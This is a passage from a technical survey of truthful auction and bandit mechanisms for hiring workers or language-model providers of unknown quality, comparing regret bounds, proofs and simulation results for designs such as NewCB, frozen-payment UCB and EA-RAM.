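The method also needs a monotone rule to start from, and many bandit algorithms are not monotone for every sequence of outcomes. Suppose the company has two untested firms, A and B. It gives the first job to the cheaper firm, the second to the other, and the third to the firm with the higher upper confidence bound minus bid. The photograph in the first job is so blurred that either firm would get it wrong, and the one in the second is so clear that either would get it right. B asks for 50 cents. If A asks for 49 cents, it does the first job, fails, and loses the third job to B. If A asks for 51 cents, it does the second job, succeeds, and gets the third. A gets more work by asking for a higher price, so the rule is not monotone and no payment rule can make A honest in every such case. The example adds one round to a counterexample that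 Babaioff and colleagues give for advertising.

UCB1 is monotone on average over the outcomes if its bonus depends on the total number of rounds rather than the current round. To prove this, Babaioff and colleagues list each agent's results by job instead of by round, so an agent's first job has the same result whichever round it falls in. A more competitive bid can then only move the agent's jobs earlier. The resulting mechanism has regret of order √(nT log T), but truthful bidding is best only on average over both the outcomes and the random draws. This guarantee does not cover an agent that expects its success rate to change during the run.

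They designed a new rule, NewCB, to get a guarantee that holds under every run of outcomes. Each round belongs to one agent, in a fixed rotation. If that agent hasn't been eliminated, it gets the round and the buyer records the result. If it has, one of the remaining agents gets the round, but the buyer ignores the result. NewCB permanently eliminates an agent when the upper bound on its value falls below another agent's lower bound.

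A more competitive bid can keep an agent in the running for longer and remove its rivals sooner, but it can't change the results the buyer records for the remaining agents, because those depend only on the rotation. NewCB is therefore monotone, and its regret is of the same order as UCB1's. But it discards a lot of data. When only three of 100 agents remain, the buyer learns something in only three rounds out of 100.

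NewCB hires one agent at a time. A buyer who hires sets of agents would need a different monotone rule, and Gatti and his coauthors failed to find one for several advertising slots.

Ghalme, Jain and colleagues (2017), in *Thompson Sampling Based Mechanisms for Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandit Problems*, avoid both the extreme lottery and the search for a monotone rule by requiring truthfulness only within each round. Their buyer uses Thompson sampling and hires the provider with the highest sampled value minus bid. The regret grows only like log T. They offer two ways to pay:

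- TSM-D calculates the payment from the average results so far and adds a margin for estimation error. The variance of the providers' earnings shrinks towards zero, but honesty is best within a round only with high probability.
- TSM-R makes the payment random, and honesty is then best within every round. When a good result is worth a dollar and the providers' rewards overlap, the variance of their earnings tends to 1/6, which is a standard deviation of about 41 cents. For the 20-cent firm in the first example, the standard deviation under resampling is about $4.90.

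Ghalme and colleagues argue that crowd workers dislike risk and don't know how many rounds are left, so they won't plan ahead. They concede that a worker with some idea of the future might still prefer to lose a round by asking for too much. These mechanisms therefore have the same weakness as AUCB when agents stay for a long time.

### When different tasks suit different agents

Monotonicity is harder to achieve when the best agent depends on the task. *Designing Truthful Contextual Multi-Armed Bandits based Sponsored Search Auctions* (Abhishek, Jain and Gujar, 2020) studies a website that describes each visitor by d numbers. An advertisement's click rate is a weighted sum of these numbers, and the site has to learn a separate set of weights for each advertiser. The paper proposes two learning rules and makes them truthful by resampling the bids.

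The simpler rule, ELinUCB-SB, works much like NewCB but compares advertisers on an average visitor and eventually drops all but one. If one advertiser appeals to daytime visitors and another to night-time visitors, the site will end up showing one group the wrong advertisement for ever, so its regret can grow in proportion to T. The rule still did well in the paper's simulations.

SupLinUCB-S can keep different advertisers for different visitors. Its regret is of order n² · √(dT log T), compared with n · √(dT log T) when the advertisers are not strategic. Abhishek and colleagues call the additional factor of n the "price of truthfulness". The factor comes from their upper bound, and they don't show that every truthful mechanism must have it. NewCB, which ignores context, doesn't have this factor.

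The factor strongly affects how soon the bound becomes useful. For g types of task, Chen and colleagues prove regret of order (ng)^(1/3) · T^(2/3) for an auction that explores first and then freezes its estimates. If d equals g, the bound for SupLinUCB-S is lower only once T exceeds about n^10 · g, ignoring constants and logarithms. With five types of task, that means about five million rounds for four agents and 50 billion for ten. Actual performance may be much better than the bound, and in simulations by Abhishek and colleagues, both of their rules had lower regret than an earlier mechanism that explored first. But a buyer with more than a handful of agents would have to rely on simulations to justify choosing SupLinUCB-S.

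### An auction for language-model providers

Patra, Damle and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful Reverse Auctions for Adaptive Selection via Contextual Multi-Armed Bandits*, apply this approach to a setting where a user sends each query to one of M language-model providers. Each provider names a price at the start. The quality of its answers varies with the query, according to weights that the user has to learn. For simplicity, they assume that a given provider uses the same number of tokens for every query.

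Their aim is to maximise what the user keeps after paying, not the total value created. They therefore rank providers by quality minus virtual cost, which Roger Myerson's theory of optimal auctions defines as

virtual cost = c + F(c)/f(c),

where F(c) is the probability that a provider's cost is at most c, and f is the corresponding density. If costs are spread evenly between zero and one dollar, the virtual cost is 2c. With a single provider of quality 1, an auction that maximises total value would always pay a dollar and leave the user with nothing. The virtual-cost auction offers 50 cents. Half of all possible providers would accept, so the user keeps 25 cents on average.

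The virtual-cost rule can leave the buyer worse off in an individual case. In the opening section's auction, it rejects firm A, which has a quality of 0.90 and a cost of 50 cents, because A's virtual cost of 1.00 exceeds its quality. It hires C for 30 cents instead. The total value falls from 40 cents to 35, and the buyer keeps 30 cents instead of 35. The rule is best only on average over the assumed distribution of costs, which the buyer has to know.

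Patra and colleagues also measure regret in virtual costs. Chen and colleagues object that this doesn't measure lost total value, excess payments or lost buyer's surplus, because virtual costs include a correction based on the distribution of costs. A small regret by this measure therefore doesn't mean that the buyer has found the providers that create the most value.

The learning rule adapts SupLinUCB-S. For each query, it starts with all the providers and goes through a series of stages, each requiring estimates twice as precise as the one before. At each stage:

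1. If the provider whose turn it is in the rotation is still in the running and its estimate is too imprecise, it gets the query and the user records the result.
2. If all the remaining estimates are precise enough, the user drops the providers whose optimistic scores are too far below the best and goes on to the next stage.
3. Otherwise, the provider with the best optimistic score gets the query, and the user doesn't use the result for learning.

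Once every remaining estimate is precise to within 1/√T, the user picks the best score. Under step 3, the user may learn from as few as one query in M, which is one reason the regret bound is of order M² · √(dT), ignoring logarithms. The constants are large. With four providers and five features per query, the main term is over 450,000 for 100,000 queries, even before its logarithmic factors. If each query is worth at most one unit, the bound doesn't help predict the actual loss.

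Patra and colleagues ran simulations of that size with four synthetic providers, 40 times each. Regret grew more slowly than the number of queries, and the loss per query shrank towards zero, whether the noise in the results was symmetric or included rare, very large values. The experiments used no real language models. They support the claim that the rule learns, but they didn't test whether a provider could gain from a false bid, so the claim that the rule is truthful depends entirely on the proof.

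Chen and colleagues identify two steps in that proof that appear to need more justification. One is the claim that bids don't affect the quality estimates because the rotation decides whose results the user records. But the rotation tests only providers still in the running, and which ones those are depends on the bids. This does no harm in NewCB, where an agent that drops out never comes back. Here, every provider returns for the next query, and one that missed a test returns with a different record than it would otherwise have had.

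The other is the claim that if one provider lowers its bid, every provider that was in the running stays in. Suppose that at some stage the user drops any provider scoring more than 0.25 below the best. A scores 0.50 and B scores 0.30, so both stay in. If A lowers its bid and its score rises to 0.60, the gap grows to 0.30 and B drops out. Chen and colleagues suggest that a weaker claim may be enough. For NewCB, Babaioff and colleagues prove that a better bid keeps the bidder in and can only remove its rivals sooner. SupLinUCB-S chooses whom to test much as Patra and colleagues' rule does, so its proof has to address the same difficulty.

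The resampling step also has an error. Patra and colleagues' procedure, ROSA, replaces a bid with a random draw between the bid and the highest possible cost, but never repeats the draw. Their definition also leaves out the condition that Babaioff and colleagues added to make the bonus match the altered rule. Their payments are therefore those of the uncorrected method, under which the 20-cent firm could gain a tenth of a cent by bidding close to zero. Repeating the draw would fix this, and even if it isn't fixed, the gain from this error alone is less than μ for each job a provider could do. The two steps that Chen and colleagues question are harder to repair, because they concern whether the learning rule is monotone. Chen and colleagues conclude that the current proof doesn't establish exact truthfulness, though the mechanism may still be approximately truthful.

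## The view that nearly truthful is good enough

Exact truthfulness requires either a long trial or a lottery over payments. A buyer can instead let agents gain a little by lying. In *VCG Mechanism Design with Unknown Agent Values under Stochastic Bandit Feedback*, Kandasamy, Gonzalez and colleagues (2020) argue that agents will probably be honest when they gain little by lying. They call a mechanism asymptotically truthful if an agent's total gain from lying grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so that the average gain per round shrinks towards zero.

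Chen and colleagues work out what a buyer can get in exchange for this weaker promise.

### One bid, many kinds of task

The model has n agents and g contexts. Each agent bids one price between zero and one dollar at the start, and that bid holds for all T rounds. In each round the buyer sees the context, hires one agent or nobody, and sees the result. The buyer has ng qualities to learn, one for each agent in each context. Bids and hires can't change which contexts come up.

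Regret here is lost surplus, where surplus is quality minus true cost. It leaves out payments, so a buyer with low regret may still be paying far too much.

Chen and colleagues compare three rules. The first is plain UCB, which hires the agent whose upper confidence bound minus bid is highest. Its regret is of order √(ngT) when bids are honest, but it isn't guaranteed to be truthful over the whole run. The second is explore-then-commit, which runs a trial, freezes the estimates, and then holds a separate auction for each context. It is exactly truthful, and its regret is of order (ng)^(1/3) · T^(2/3).

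The third, frozen-payment UCB, is new:

1. For M rounds, the buyer hires without looking at the bids and pays a dollar per job.
2. It uses the trial results to work out a critical price for each agent in each context. These prices never change again.
3. In every later round, it hires the agent with the highest upper confidence bound minus bid, or nobody if every score is below zero, and pays the frozen price.
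4. It uses each new result to improve its hiring, but not its prices.

The recommended trial length is about √(ngT) rounds, short enough to keep the regret at the order of plain UCB.

Both kinds of trial need enough results for every agent in every context. With 100 firms and ten types of photograph, a trial of √(ngT) rounds takes 3,162 of 10,000 rounds and gives only about three results per firm and type. A type of photograph that first appears after the trial has no usable prices.

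### What freezing the prices achieves

In the earlier example of a strong firm with a single rival, critical prices set round by round sank to the strong firm's own bid, which left it almost no profit if it was honest. A frozen price stays near 55 cents, give or take the error from the trial, so an honest firm earns about 25 cents on each of some 9,800 jobs. If the firm asked for 50 cents, the price would stay the same and the firm would lose about 1,700 jobs.

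Firms can still gain by misstating their costs because the frozen prices may be wrong. Suppose the company can hire one firm or nobody, and the firm's quality is 0.70, so its critical price should be 70 cents. If the firm does well in the trial, the company may freeze the price at 75 cents. If the firm's cost is 72 cents and it bids honestly, the company will eventually learn that the work isn't worth 72 cents and stop hiring it. The firm can keep the job by bidding 60 cents instead, and it then makes 3 cents a round at the frozen price.

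If the firm does badly in the trial, the price may be 65 cents. A firm whose cost is 68 cents then loses 3 cents on every job it wins by bidding honestly, and would rather ask for a dollar and get no work. So frozen-payment UCB, unlike explore-then-commit, doesn't guarantee that an honest agent never loses money. Chen and colleagues prove only that an honest agent's expected loss after the trial is at most their bound on the gain from lying.

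That limit has two parts:

gain from lying ≤ about T · √(ng/M) + ng/ρ²,

ignoring logarithms. The first part is the price error, √(ng/M), added up over T rounds. With the recommended trial it comes to (ng/T)^(1/4) per round, so for a fixed number of agents and contexts it shrinks like T^(−1/4). The second part covers hiring mistakes that hurt an honest agent, and ρ is a margin by which the best choice must beat the others.

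### The margin condition

Chen and colleagues assume that in every context, when the agent in question bids honestly, the best choice beats the second-best by at least ρ. Hiring nobody counts as a choice worth zero. Without this gap, UCB keeps switching between the top candidates for a long time. With it, UCB can wrongly hire an agent only while that agent's bonus is above ρ/2. The bonus falls below that level after about log T / ρ² jobs for each of the ng combinations of agent and context. To get the T^(−1/4) rate, ρ must be at least of order √(ng) · T^(−3/8), again ignoring logarithms.

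The condition fails when two agents are nearly tied in some context, or when an agent's cost nearly equals the value of its work. If costs and qualities vary smoothly, the chance of a gap smaller than ρ is at most of order g(n + 1)²ρ. The factor g(n + 1)² is 48 for three agents and three contexts, but 10,201 for 100 agents and one context. A large pool of similar agents, which made AUCB safer, is therefore the worst case for this theorem. If the labelling company's 100 firms have scores half a cent apart, the second part of the limit allows four million mistakes in 10,000 rounds.

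The condition looks stricter than necessary because the proof assumes that every mistake costs the honest agent a full dollar. Suppose agent A would create 40 cents of surplus and agent B 39. A's correct critical price is then one cent above its cost, so if the buyer hires B by mistake, A loses a cent. In general, a mistake costs an honest agent no more than the surplus the buyer loses in that round, apart from the price error that the first part already covers. The agent's total loss from mistakes is then at most the regret of UCB, about √(ngT), which is less than the total price error. By this argument, the T^(−1/4) rate holds even with near-ties.

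The price error is the more serious problem for a buyer with many agents. With 100 firms, one context and 10,000 rounds, (ng/T)^(1/4) is 0.32, or 32 cents a round, ignoring constant factors. A guarantee that no firm can gain more than that is of little use when a job is worth at most a dollar.

### Why frozen prices force a trade-off

A longer trial makes the prices more accurate but wastes more rounds. Chen and colleagues prove that no mechanism with frozen prices can avoid this trade-off. Their proof uses the case of one firm that the buyer can hire or not.

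After M trial results, the buyer knows the firm's quality only to within about 1/√M. The firm's cost could be slightly below its true quality or slightly above it, and an efficient buyer would hire the low-cost type and turn away the high-cost type. If the buyer tells them apart by their bids, the error in the frozen price gives one type a reason to imitate the other. The high-cost type wants the work if the price is too high, and the low-cost type wants to avoid it if the price is too low. If the buyer treats both types alike, it makes the wrong choice for one of them. Either way, there is a loss of order 1/√M in each remaining round.

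The trial has its own cost. Suppose the firm's work is worth 50 cents, and its cost is either nothing or a dollar. A buyer who ignores the bid hires both types equally often, so averaged over the two cases it loses at least 25 cents per trial round. Adding the two losses gives, up to constants,

regret + possible gain from lying ≥ M + (T − M)/√M.

For a million rounds, the right-hand side is:

| Trial rounds, M | Trial loss, M | Loss from price error, (T − M)/√M | Total |
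|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 31,600 | 32,600 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 9,900 | 19,900 |
| 100,000 | 100,000 | 2,800 | 102,800 |

The total is smallest when M is around T^(2/3), where it is also of order T^(2/3). A frozen-price mechanism with regret near √T has to use a trial of about √T rounds, so it must allow a possible gain from lying of order T^(3/4). Frozen-payment UCB matches this dependence on T.

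With a trial of T^(2/3) rounds, frozen-payment UCB limits the total gain from lying to about T^(2/3). But its regret is then of the same order as that of explore-then-commit, under which agents gain nothing by lying. So in the worst-case theory, a buyer has no reason to choose frozen-payment UCB with a trial that long.

The lower bound covers only mechanisms that fix their prices from a trial that ignored the bids. It does not apply to resampling, because resampling makes payments random, and it might not apply to a mechanism that kept correcting its prices. Chen and colleagues call for payment rules that can use later results without letting an agent's bid influence the evidence used to set its own price.

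The bound also covers an agent that chooses its bid after seeing the trial results. In the mechanism, agents bid before the trial, when they can't know whether their price will come out too high or too low. The upper limit of T^(3/4) still applies to them, but the most they can gain may be much less.

Kandasamy and colleagues find a similar obstacle even when every agent is honest. They study a seller, such as a cloud-computing provider, whose customers learn what a service is worth only by using it and then report back. The seller wants to charge each customer for the loss it causes the others, as in the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) auction, which extends Vickrey's idea to many goods. To calculate that price, the seller must know what it would do without that customer, so it has to try arrangements it would otherwise avoid. Kandasamy and colleagues prove that the largest of three losses (n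 times the lost total value, the customers' losses and the seller's loss) is at least of order T^(2/3). Chen and colleagues can get regret near √T because their measure leaves out who gains or loses from a wrong price.

### What the simulation shows

Chen and colleagues tested their mechanism with three agents and three contexts. Each agent is the best choice in one context, by at least 25 cents. To look for damaging lies, they searched over bids at ten-cent intervals, plus the true costs. The search could use knowledge of how each run turned out, which real agents wouldn't have when they bid. It was a stress test, and the bids it found need not be an equilibrium. The table gives average regret over 40 repetitions:

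| Rounds | Frozen-payment UCB, honest bids | Frozen-payment UCB, searched bids | Standard error, searched bids | Explore-then-commit, honest bids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 370 | 805 | 324 | 712 |
| 100,000 | 412 | 651 | 226 | 1,123 |
| 200,000 | 451 | 455 | 2.7 | 1,786 |
| 500,000 | 500 | 502 | 3.4 | 3,289 |
| 1,000,000 | 528 | 531 | 3.5 | 5,235 |

At a million rounds, the false bids barely matter, and frozen-payment UCB has about a tenth of the regret of explore-then-commit. At 50,000 rounds, this advantage can disappear. The standard error is so large at 50,000 rounds that a few very bad runs probably account for most of the increase in regret.

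The likely reason is the length of the trial, which was √T rounds in these tests. At 50,000 rounds, the trial lasts only 224 rounds, which gives about 25 results for each agent and context, and a frozen price is typically off by about ten cents. Occasionally the error exceeds the 25-cent margin and gives an agent a reason to price itself out of work it should do or to take work it shouldn't. At a million rounds, each price is based on about 111 results and the typical error is around five cents, so this almost never happens. The test would have been harder if some agents had been nearly tied. It also measured only lost value, not how much agents gained by lying.

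The tenfold advantage comes more from the difference in trial length than from the learning afterwards. In this example, a trial round loses about 25 cents on average. The formula for explore-then-commit sets 20,801 trial rounds out of a million, and these account for about $5,226 of its $5,235 regret. With a trial of 1,000 rounds, the length that frozen-payment UCB used, explore-then-commit would have lost about $250 and then almost certainly have chosen the right agent in every context. It would have had half the regret of frozen-payment UCB and been exactly truthful. But to choose such a short trial safely, a buyer would have to know beforehand that the agents were this far apart. If two of them had been three cents apart, explore-then-commit could easily have picked the wrong one after 1,000 rounds and kept it for the rest of the run.

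### Ignoring small differences between agents

Padmanabhan and colleagues' Δ-UCB mechanism is designed for a buyer willing to make that kind of assumption. It remains exactly truthful and avoids the T^(2/3) bound by changing the goal so that losses smaller than Δ per round don't count.

Babaioff and colleagues proved a trade-off between easy and hard cases. Δ-UCB has only logarithmic regret when the best agent is well ahead, so the buyer has to accept ordinary regret that grows in proportion to T in the worst case.

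Padmanabhan and colleagues defend the change by saying that even ordinary UCB has regret proportional to T if the gap between agents is 1/T. This is wrong, because with a gap of 1/T the regret over T rounds is at most one unit, whichever agent the buyer hires. Only the formula log T / Δ becomes that large. In the hard cases of the lower bound, the gap is much larger than 1/T, so a permanent mistake is well worth avoiding.

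The prescribed trial lengths are also conservative. For the simulation's three agents, with Δ at 0.25 and a separate trial in each context, the formula gives about 16,000 rounds out of a million, not much less than explore-then-commit used. Padmanabhan and colleagues also extend the mechanism to several advertising slots, but they keep the same number of trial rounds even though each round produces several results. With Δ at 0.1, a company that hired ten of 100 firms at a time could use the extra results to cut the trial from 737,000 rounds to about 74,000, which is still far more than the 10,000 rounds it plans.

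### Small gains over a long run

The obvious objection to approximate truthfulness is that an agent cares about its total profit, not its profit per round. With a fixed number of agents and contexts, and ignoring constants and logarithms, frozen-payment UCB gives these figures for jobs worth up to a dollar:

| Rounds | Regret with honest bids | Limit on gain per round | Limit on total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
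| 10,000 | $100 | 10 cents | $1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | $1,000 | 3.2 cents | $31,600 |
| 100,000,000 | $10,000 | 1 cent | $1,000,000 |

The gain per round from lying shrinks, but the total gain keeps growing. An agent has to find a profitable lie only once, because its bid holds for the whole run, and a firm might well pay a consultant to help find one for a chance at $31,600.

Defenders can reply that these are upper limits, and that an agent would need to know which way its price was wrong to come close to them. They can also reply that an agent that expects to earn 25 cents a round would make $250,000 of honest profit over a million rounds, and a false bid puts some of that at risk. The second argument fails for an agent that the buyer seldom hires, because it has little honest profit to lose.

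*Dynamic Cost-Per-Action Mechanisms and Applications to Online Advertising* (Nazerzadeh, Saberi and Vohra, 2007) takes this into account with a stricter standard, which requires the gain from lying to become negligible compared with the agent's honest profit. In some rounds, the mechanism gives the item free to an agent chosen at random, so even weak agents have something to lose. The free items must be worth much more in total than the errors in the estimates. With M free rounds, those errors add up to about T/√M, so by the usual calculation M has to grow faster than T^(2/3), which brings back the slow rate.

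Even this standard assumes that everyone else is honest, so it is open to Babaioff and colleagues' objection that agents may lie because they expect others to lie. The objection is weaker against frozen-payment UCB, because Chen and colleagues' limit applies whatever fixed prices the other agents name. It is stronger against the version of Kandasamy and colleagues' mechanism that learns from every round, because that version's guarantee holds only if each of the other agents reports consistently throughout. Kandasamy and colleagues recommend this version mainly for settings where they don't expect agents to be very strategic.

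A small gain for the liar can also mean a larger loss for everyone else. In the opening section's auction, firm A created 40 cents of surplus per job, and firm C, with a cost of 25 cents, created 35. C should win only if it asks for less than 20 cents. If a lucky trial fixes C's payment at 26 cents, C can ask for 15 cents, take nearly all of A's work and make one cent per job. Each of those jobs creates five cents less surplus than if A had done it.

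The regret bound of √(ngT) assumes that no agent exploits errors in the frozen prices. If agents do, the lost value per round can be as large as the price error, which adds up to about T^(3/4) over the run, worse than the T^(2/3) of explore-then-commit. Frozen-payment UCB is therefore a good choice only if agents ignore small gains, can't find them, or are so far apart in quality and cost that errors in the prices don't matter.

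## The view that quality should be reported or predicted, not explored

All the mechanisms so far leave the buyer to find out how good each agent is. But a language-model provider has usually tested its models and seen them fail for other customers, so it may know their quality on a given task better than a new buyer could after a hundred jobs. The view in this section is that the buyer should get that knowledge from the provider, or predict quality from existing data, instead of paying for trials.

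Chen, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Aware Reverse Auction Mechanism for Large Language Model Routing*, give two reasons for leaving the prediction to providers. First, the buyer bears the risk of a failed job, but the provider has most of the information about that risk. Second, a buyer that profiles every model itself has to repeat the work for each new one. With 100 trial jobs at a dollar each, the labelling company would spend up to $100 on every firm that joined its pool before knowing whether to use that firm.

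Asking providers how good they are doesn't work alone, because a provider will overstate its success rate if that gets it more work. So the buyer has to make false claims expensive for the provider.

### Payment that depends on the result

*Fault tolerant mechanism design* (Porter, Ronen and colleagues, 2008) studies agents who privately know both their cost and their chance of success. If the buyer picks the agent with the highest claimed success rate and pays a fixed sum for success, an agent with no costs will always claim to be certain of succeeding. The usual Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payment fails too, because it rewards an agent for its claimed contribution rather than its actual one.

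Their mechanism uses the claims to choose the agent and the result to pay it. If success is worth V to the buyer, an agent's score is V times its claimed success rate, minus its claimed cost. The agent with the highest score gets the task, provided the score is positive, and

payment = (V if it succeeds, otherwise 0) − best competing score.

In their example, V is 210 and there are three agents:

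| Agent | Cost | Success rate | Score if honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 0.5 | 75 |
| 2 | 100 | 1.0 | 110 |
| 3 | 60 | 0.9 | 129 |

If everyone is honest, agent 3 gets the task. It receives 100 if it succeeds and owes the buyer 110 if it fails, so it receives 79 on average and makes a profit of 19.

Suppose agent 1 claims it never fails. Its score rises to 180 and it wins. The best competing score is agent 3's 129, so agent 1 receives 81 when it succeeds and owes 129 when it fails. Each outcome happens half the time, so it loses 24 on average. It also spends 30 on the attempt, which brings its expected loss to 54.

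A winner's expected profit is its true score minus the best competing score, whatever it claimed. Agent 1 won a job by exaggerating, but its true score was below the best competing score, so its expected profit was negative.

The same rule works when the labelling company hires ten firms and the total value is the sum of their individual values. If the eleventh-highest score is 30 cents, each hired firm receives 70 cents for a correct label and owes 30 cents for a wrong one. A firm that is right 85% of the time averages 55 cents per label, which is what it would have received if the company had known its quality.

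The T^(2/3) lower bound doesn't apply here, because it concerns agents who report only a price. The company also doesn't need to keep records, so a firm can't gain by changing what the company learns from one round to the next, as it could under AUCB. But each firm has to know its own success rate and care only about its average profit.

Paying for results also discourages providers from lowering quality to save money. Saig, Garbuz and colleagues (2026) warn in *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* that a provider may secretly answer with a cheaper model, since the user can't see which model produced the text. Under Porter and colleagues' payment, the provider gains from switching models only if its savings exceed the buyer's loss in value. Porter and colleagues note that many of their results still hold when agents can fail on purpose.

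The drawback is that an agent can end up owing money after an honest attempt. Porter and colleagues had no general way to avoid this. A fixed fee large enough to cover every possible loss would make the mechanism far too expensive. But if the buyer can verify costs afterwards, it can reimburse each agent and add a small share of the surplus the job actually created, so that an agent can lose only a small amount.

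A further problem arises when the value of a set of agents isn't the sum of their individual values. Suppose a project is worth 3 to the buyer only if two agents each complete a different part, and nobody else can do either part. An agent with a cost of 2 must receive at least 2. An agent with no costs could claim a cost of 2, so a truthful mechanism must pay it at least 2 as well. If neither agent has any costs, the buyer pays at least 4 for a project worth 3. Porter and colleagues prove that in such cases no mechanism can always choose the best allocation, keep agents honest and protect both sides from expected losses.

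### When a fallible judge decides what counts as success

Porter and colleagues assume that the buyer can tell whether a task succeeded. Chen, Xin and colleagues drop this assumption in their Error-Aware Reverse Auction Mechanism, or EA-RAM. For each query, it works like this:

1. The buyer commits to an automatic judge and sends the query to every provider.
2. Each provider predicts the chance that the judge will accept its answer, multiplies this by the value V, subtracts its cost, and bids the result.
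3. The provider with the highest bid answers the query, or nobody does if no bid is positive.
4. The winner receives V if the judge accepts the answer and nothing if it doesn't, minus the runner-up's bid (or zero if that is negative) in either case.

The judge may accept bad answers or reject good ones, so its acceptance rate h can differ from the true success rate p. The provider may also predict h wrongly and expect a different acceptance rate, g. Since the judge's verdict determines the payment, a provider does best to base its bid on g, even if it knows that p is different.

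Chen, Xin and colleagues prove that, by its own beliefs, a provider can do no better than to bid V · g − cost, whatever its rivals bid. The proof assumes that rivals' bids would tell the provider nothing new about how the judge will treat its answer. This is a strong assumption for language tasks, because low bids from every rival suggest that the question is hard. Chen, Xin and colleagues therefore also prove a weaker result, that if learning the best rival bid could change a provider's estimate by at most δ, no false bid can gain it more than Vδ. For a query worth a dollar and a change of at most five percentage points, the gain is at most five cents.

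An honest provider also never expects to lose money, but its expectation may be wrong. In their simulated market, V is 20, and the best provider has a cost of 13.80 and a success rate of 95%. Its score is 5.25 and the runner-up's is 4.81. With a perfect judge, the winner makes 1.39 when it succeeds and loses 18.61 when it fails, for an average profit of 0.44. If the judge accepts its answers 2.2 percentage points less often than the provider expects, its average profit falls to zero.

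The buyer keeps the runner-up's score plus V · (p − h) on average. A judge that is too lenient makes h larger than p, which costs the buyer money. If only one provider bids, the runner-up's score is zero, and any judge that is too lenient overall makes the buyer lose money on average. Chen, Xin and colleagues show that the buyer avoids an expected loss if the judge is strict enough on average, or if the runner-up's score is large enough to cover the judge's errors.

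Errors can also send a query to the wrong provider. The limit on the resulting loss is

expected loss per query ≤ 2 · V · L · (M_judge + M_provider).

In their model, a provider's ability and the query's difficulty determine a score, and an S-shaped curve turns that score into a chance of success. L is the curve's steepest slope, which is 1/4 for the logistic curve in their simulation. The two M terms are the typical sizes of the errors, on the same scale as the score. An error of 0.5 would change a 50% chance of success to 62%. If both errors are that large, the bound is 10 in the simulated market, but even choosing the worst of the five providers would lose only 6.70. So the bound shows that the loss shrinks in proportion to the errors, but it is too loose to indicate much about the actual loss when errors are moderate.

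The two errors can partly cancel out. Suppose an answer is worth a dollar, and a provider with a cost of 50 cents succeeds 80% of the time. The judge accepts only 70% of its answers, but the provider expects it to accept 80%. The provider bids 30 cents, which is its true surplus, so the query goes to the right provider. If the best rival bid is 25 cents, the provider expects to make five cents but loses five on average, which gives it a good reason to leave.

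### How well the auction routes real queries

Chen, Xin and colleagues tested EA-RAM on RouterBench, a dataset of recorded answers and costs from 11 language models. They gave each model a small neural network that predicts from the question whether the model will answer correctly, and trained another network as the judge. The table gives quality averaged over a shared range of costs. The last column adds "local information" with a weight of 20%, based on the model's record on the ten most similar training questions.

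| Dataset | Best of five central routers | EA-RAM | EA-RAM with local information |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP (programming) | 0.775 | 0.805 | 0.821 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 0.656 | 0.673 | 0.675 |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 0.899 | 0.904 | 0.913 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 0.783 | 0.785 | 0.789 |
| Winogrande (common sense) | 0.792 | 0.794 | 0.813 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 0.896 | 0.897 | 0.899 |

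EA-RAM did best on every dataset, though by less than 0.003 on three of them. The experiment doesn't test the main argument for the auction, which is that providers know things the buyer doesn't. Everything the predictors learned from, including the local information, came from recorded answers that a central buyer could also have used. The experiment also didn't include providers trying to profit from false bids. Chen, Xin and colleagues estimated the value of better knowledge by mixing a little of the correct answer into each prediction. Giving the correct answer a weight of only 10% raised quality on MMLU from 0.785 to 0.900.

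They also tested a noisy judge by combining a language model's score, from DeepSeek-V3.2, with the true result. EA-RAM lost the least value at every weighting. But an answer passed if the combined score was at least 0.5. If both scores run from 0 to 1 and the true result is always 0 or 1, the language model can't change whether an answer passes when its weight is below one half, so the results for those weights don't test robustness to a bad judge.

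The measured time saved by not profiling models is small. As the pool grew from three models to 11, the central router needed about 12 seconds of retraining and EA-RAM's buyer needed none. Collecting graded answers from each new model is a bigger burden than retraining, and EA-RAM leaves that to the provider. EA-RAM also reduces privacy, because all 11 providers see the user's question though only one gets the job.

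### Predicting quality from the buyer's side

A buyer that doesn't trust providers' predictions can make its own from the jobs it hands out anyway. *IEMAS* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a hub that matches many clients' requests with many language-model agents at once. The hub keeps separate predictors of each agent's quality, delay and cost, and updates them after every job. The predictors are decision trees that grow as data arrive. Their inputs are the length of the request, how busy the agent is, and how much of the conversation the agent has already processed.

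The last of these matters because a model can store its work on earlier parts of a conversation in a cache. If the next question goes to the same agent, it can reuse that work and answer faster and more cheaply than a different agent, which would have to process the whole conversation again.

The hub calculates the net value of every possible match, which is the client's value for the predicted quality and speed minus the agent's predicted cost. It then finds the set of matches with the highest total net value, within each agent's capacity. Clients pay by the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule. Suppose two clients want an agent's last free place, the job costs 3 cents, and they value it at 11 and 8 cents. The first client gets the place and pays 8 cents, which covers the 3-cent cost and the 5-cent surplus that the other client loses.

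Liu and colleagues prove that clients do best by reporting their true values, but they assume that agents report their costs honestly, because the hub can count tokens and multiply by the agent's prices. But the hub can't see what a token costs the provider, so the provider could set its prices too high. In the basic version, agents receive only their declared costs, which gives them the same reason to exaggerate as a labelling firm that receives whatever it asks for. Liu and colleagues mention that the hub could also give agents payments or rebates, but they don't analyse agents' incentives. The proof also takes the predictions as given, although they depend on earlier matches.

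They report that IEMAS reduces average cost by 35% and delay by up to 2.9 times. Both figures are comparisons with particular rivals. This table compares IEMAS with the best rival on each measure, where delay is the time until the first word of an answer appears:

| Dataset | IEMAS cost | Lowest rival cost | IEMAS delay | Shortest rival delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA (conversations) | 6.94 | 9.53 | 355 ms | 342 ms |
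| QuAC (long conversations) | 15.87 | 15.37 | 162 ms | 189 ms |
| HotpotQA (reasoning) | 28.69 | 34.18 | 284 ms | 372 ms |

The 35% saving on CoQA is measured against a rival with a cost of 10.51, and it falls to 27% against the cheapest rival. The 2.9-fold reduction is for QuAC, where random routing was only 17% slower than IEMAS. Even so, IEMAS had the lowest cost on two datasets and the shortest delay on two. Much of the benefit probably comes from the cache, since IEMAS reused 80% of earlier work on CoQA, compared with 53% for the next best method. A buyer could get that benefit without an auction by sending follow-up questions to the same agent.

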